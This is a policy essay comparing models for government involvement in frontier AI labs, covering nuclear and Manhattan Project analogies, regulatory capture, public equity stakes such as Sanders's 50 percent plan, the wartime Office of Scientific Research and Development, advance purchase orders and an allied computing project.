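Rebecca Gibbons, a political scientist who studies nuclear weapons, thinks comparisons with the bomb are misdirecting AI policy. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the weapons could kill huge numbers of people within half an hour. The head of an AI lab can also make a dangerous decision by releasing a model, but the harm would come later, when other people used it for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Gibbons cites two experts who found no nuclear equivalent to giving the public such an adaptable technology.

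Hanford is a limited precedent for lab-led AI because DuPont delivered all its plutonium to one customer, which could lock it away, while a lab may give millions of people access to a model. Neither the lab nor the government can supervise every use. Owning the factory gave the Army control over the plutonium, but owning a data center would not give the government similar control over a model the public already uses.

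Gibbons finds the comparison useful in one respect, because it highlights the danger of leaving enormous decisions to one person. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to launch nuclear weapons first, and many people have similar worries about the heads of AI labs, whom voters can't replace as they can a president. Gibbons wants the government to have more time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, but a program dedicated to "racing" toward AGI, as the commission proposed, could give it less.

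Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rejects the nuclear comparison because people use his chips for video games and medical imaging. An essay in The Cairo Review quotes him as saying that he recommends the chips to his family but "doesn't advocate atomic bombs to anybody." Huang has a commercial interest in avoiding export controls. The essay also argues that when lab leaders describe AI as a weapon, they strengthen the case for state control and may convince Chinese officials that the labs already belong to an American weapons program.

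These are good reasons not to copy the Manhattan Project's secrecy or haste, but weaker reasons to ignore its contracts, because an indemnity changes a company's incentives whether it makes plutonium or software.

### Capture and lost innovation

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, opposes state ownership of AI in any form. In a June 2026 essay he argued that nobody knows in advance which ideas will work, so companies have to discover them by competing. If the state owned part of the industry, officials would have to decide which companies and designs to support, and companies would put more effort into pleasing officials and less into improving their products. Some of today's leading labs were unknown a few years ago, and Thierer fears that a system of licenses and reviews would keep out their successors.

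Thierer's best evidence comes from regulated industries. In 1971 the economist Alfred Kahn wrote that a commission responsible for an industry comes to identify the public's interest with that of the companies it relies on. President Carter later appointed Kahn to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and fares. Kahn decided that the airlines' influence over the board was too entrenched to fix and worked with Congress to dismantle it. The Pentagon's defense of AT&T in the 1950s fits Kahn's description, and the rise in telecommunications patents after AT&T's breakup supports Thierer's belief in competition.

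Thierer also worries about free speech. He argues that officials could press a lab to change its models' answers if they had power over it like the Trump administration's over U.S. Steel. The administration has used its special share in that company to stop it from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. A stake's terms determine how much control it gives, and the government's shares in Intel give it little.

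Thierer gives the government too little credit for past innovation. He attributes the internet's success to entrepreneurs' freedom to experiment, but the Pentagon paid for ARPANET, the network the internet grew from. Private ownership also offers less protection than he suggests. A federal judge found that officials retaliated against Anthropic in 2026 for criticizing them, even though the government owned no part of the company. Thierer would rely on broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. Such rules would make favoritism harder, but they might fit poorly if only a few labs can build the most dangerous models.

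### Public shares in private labs

In 2026, several politicians and companies proposed public stakes in the labs, a feature that none of the four contractor models had. On June 5, Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a "Public Wealth Fund." Anthropic was not taking part.

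Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a much larger plan on June 18. It would give the public half of each company with more than $200 million in annual AI sales through a one-time tax paid in stock, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). A seven-member commission would use the shares' voting rights to oppose corporate decisions that harmed ordinary Americans, Quartz (2026) reported. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders argues that everyone should benefit from the wealth AI creates because it is built on humanity's collective knowledge.

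Sanders values the fund at $7 trillion and hopes that it could pay each American more than $1,000 a year. For about 340 million people, that comes to:

340 million × $1,000 = $340 billion

The fund would have to pay out nearly 5 percent of its value every year. A lab that spends everything it earns cannot pay dividends, and Anthropic's operating expenses slightly exceeded its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The money would have to come from more profitable companies or from selling shares, and selling shares would gradually reduce the public's votes.

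Texas and New Mexico have had public investment funds for decades, mainly to pay for education, and 67 countries have one, according to the bill (Fortune, 2026). But many of these funds invest oil money, which is very different from taking half of existing companies. Critics quoted by The Center Square predicted that the bill would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and drive work overseas.

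The more modest idea had support from inside the industry. In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 percent of the company, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026) recounts that Sam Altman was suggesting other leading AI companies do the same. Vice President JD Vance had already said that Trump supported a public stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*. Later in July, Wilkins and Tucker's *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (2026) defended such stakes and argued that critics overlook the civic benefits. The reports about OpenAI described talks, not a completed deal, and Sanders's bill has not become law.

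A 5 percent stake would bring the public some money but little control. With half the votes, the commission could block a major decision, but it might hesitate to do so, because stopping a lab from releasing a dangerous model could lower the value of the fund's shares and everyone's payment. A regulator without shares would not face that conflict.

### The wartime research office

The Office of Scientific Research and Development may be a better wartime precedent than the Manhattan Project. Gross and Sampat (2022) argue in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* that people looking for wartime lessons often overlook it. Led by Vannevar Bush, this civilian agency managed the early atomic research before the Army took over. It spent $536 million on more than 2,500 contracts for radar, penicillin, rockets and dozens of other problems.

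Bush's agency hired universities and companies instead of doing the research itself. Its scientists worked with military officers to define a problem and choose a contractor, who could often start before signing a full contract. Contracts lasted about six months at a time and required a final report but did not specify research methods. When the agency was unsure which approach would work, it paid rival teams to try several.

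Companies objected most to the patent terms. The agency first wanted to decide who would own each invention, and several companies refused to sign. They were lending their best people and knowledge they had developed at their own expense, and might have lost the right to use the results. A compromise let companies patent their inventions and gave the government a free license for military use. The agency kept the stricter terms for some work, including major university programs that relied on government equipment and staff. It also switched the atomic contracts to the stricter terms once a bomb looked possible.

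This history helps explain the 2025 agreements in a way that Hanford cannot. Frontier labs bring valuable technology and want to keep it, whereas DuPont insisted on giving up its patent rights. The Pentagon also hired four labs for similar work, much as Bush's agency spread its risk across contractors. The change in the atomic contracts shows that a government can accept private ownership at first and demand more as a technology becomes more dangerous.

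The comparison fails on money and expertise. The agency spent a little over $9 billion in total, in 2022 dollars, which is about half of Anthropic's operating expenses for one quarter of 2026. By October 1941 its research had involved 78 percent of the country's top physicists, while most leading AI researchers now work for the labs. The agency also had conflicts of interest. MIT's president helped run it, and MIT received most of its radar money. Gross and Sampat warn that much of the agency's history comes from participants who had policies to promote.

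### Ordering the result in advance

Laye would rather copy Operation Warp Speed, the federal program that sped up COVID-19 vaccines in 2020. Companies developed competing vaccines, while the government helped pay for research and ordered doses before anyone knew which vaccines would work. For AI, Laye wants the government to define the goal, set tests, fund a few ambitious projects, coordinate computing power and protect the labs from spies.

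None of the four older models depends on advance orders for competing private products. Such orders could be useful where a lab's ordinary customers will not pay for something the public needs. For example, the government could promise to buy an AI system that finds and repairs security flaws in hospital computers if the system passes a demanding test. Several labs could compete for the order and keep ownership of their AI models.

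The approach suits general AI less well. Clinical trials could show whether a vaccine prevented disease, and a separate regulator decided whether to authorize it. Nobody has an equally accepted test of whether a general AI system is safe. Labs also don't need a federal order to make their models more capable, because they already expect to profit from it. Laye wrote that he was certain the right coordination would, within a year, produce AI that sped up AI research tenfold, but he gave little evidence for that timeline.

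Gross and Sampat think even the pandemic response was too narrow, because it concentrated on vaccines when dozens of other problems needed research. An AI program aimed only at reaching one level of capability could similarly neglect security and testing.

### A project with allies

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership among the US government, its allies and leading companies. They would buy advanced chips together, build a computing cluster in the United States and train a frontier model on it. He compares this to the F-35 program, in which allied countries helped pay for the aircraft. Larger contributors got more access to the technology and a better place in line.

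Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. He puts the allied project first on five, including legitimacy, safety and resistance to misuse. He puts the national project first on security and the private one first on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgments, and he acknowledges that experts disagree. His main argument is that a government with partners would have to explain its plans to them, which would make it harder for one leader to misuse the AI or prepare a surprise attack.

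The proposal addresses dependence on other countries, which the four domestic models largely leave out. A Dutch company makes essential chipmaking machines, and a Taiwanese company makes the most advanced chips. Japanese funding is helping build the power supply for OpenAI's campus in Ohio. Yet when the US government cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models in June 2026, its allies had no formal way to challenge the decision.

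Belfield's partnership might not give the US government's partners much more power. He expects the US to make the decisions after notifying or consulting them, though they could object or withdraw. The F-35 is also a discouraging example, and Belfield himself mentions its notorious delays and cost overruns.

The partnership would eventually absorb the remaining private projects, partly by getting first claim on advanced chips. But labs that can raise their own money would have little reason to join. In 2024 Belfield thought that a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars would force even the richest companies to risk their future on it. Private companies have since agreed to build on that scale in Ohio. If their investors lose confidence before the campus is finished, a group of governments with money to lend would be much more likely to get the labs to join.
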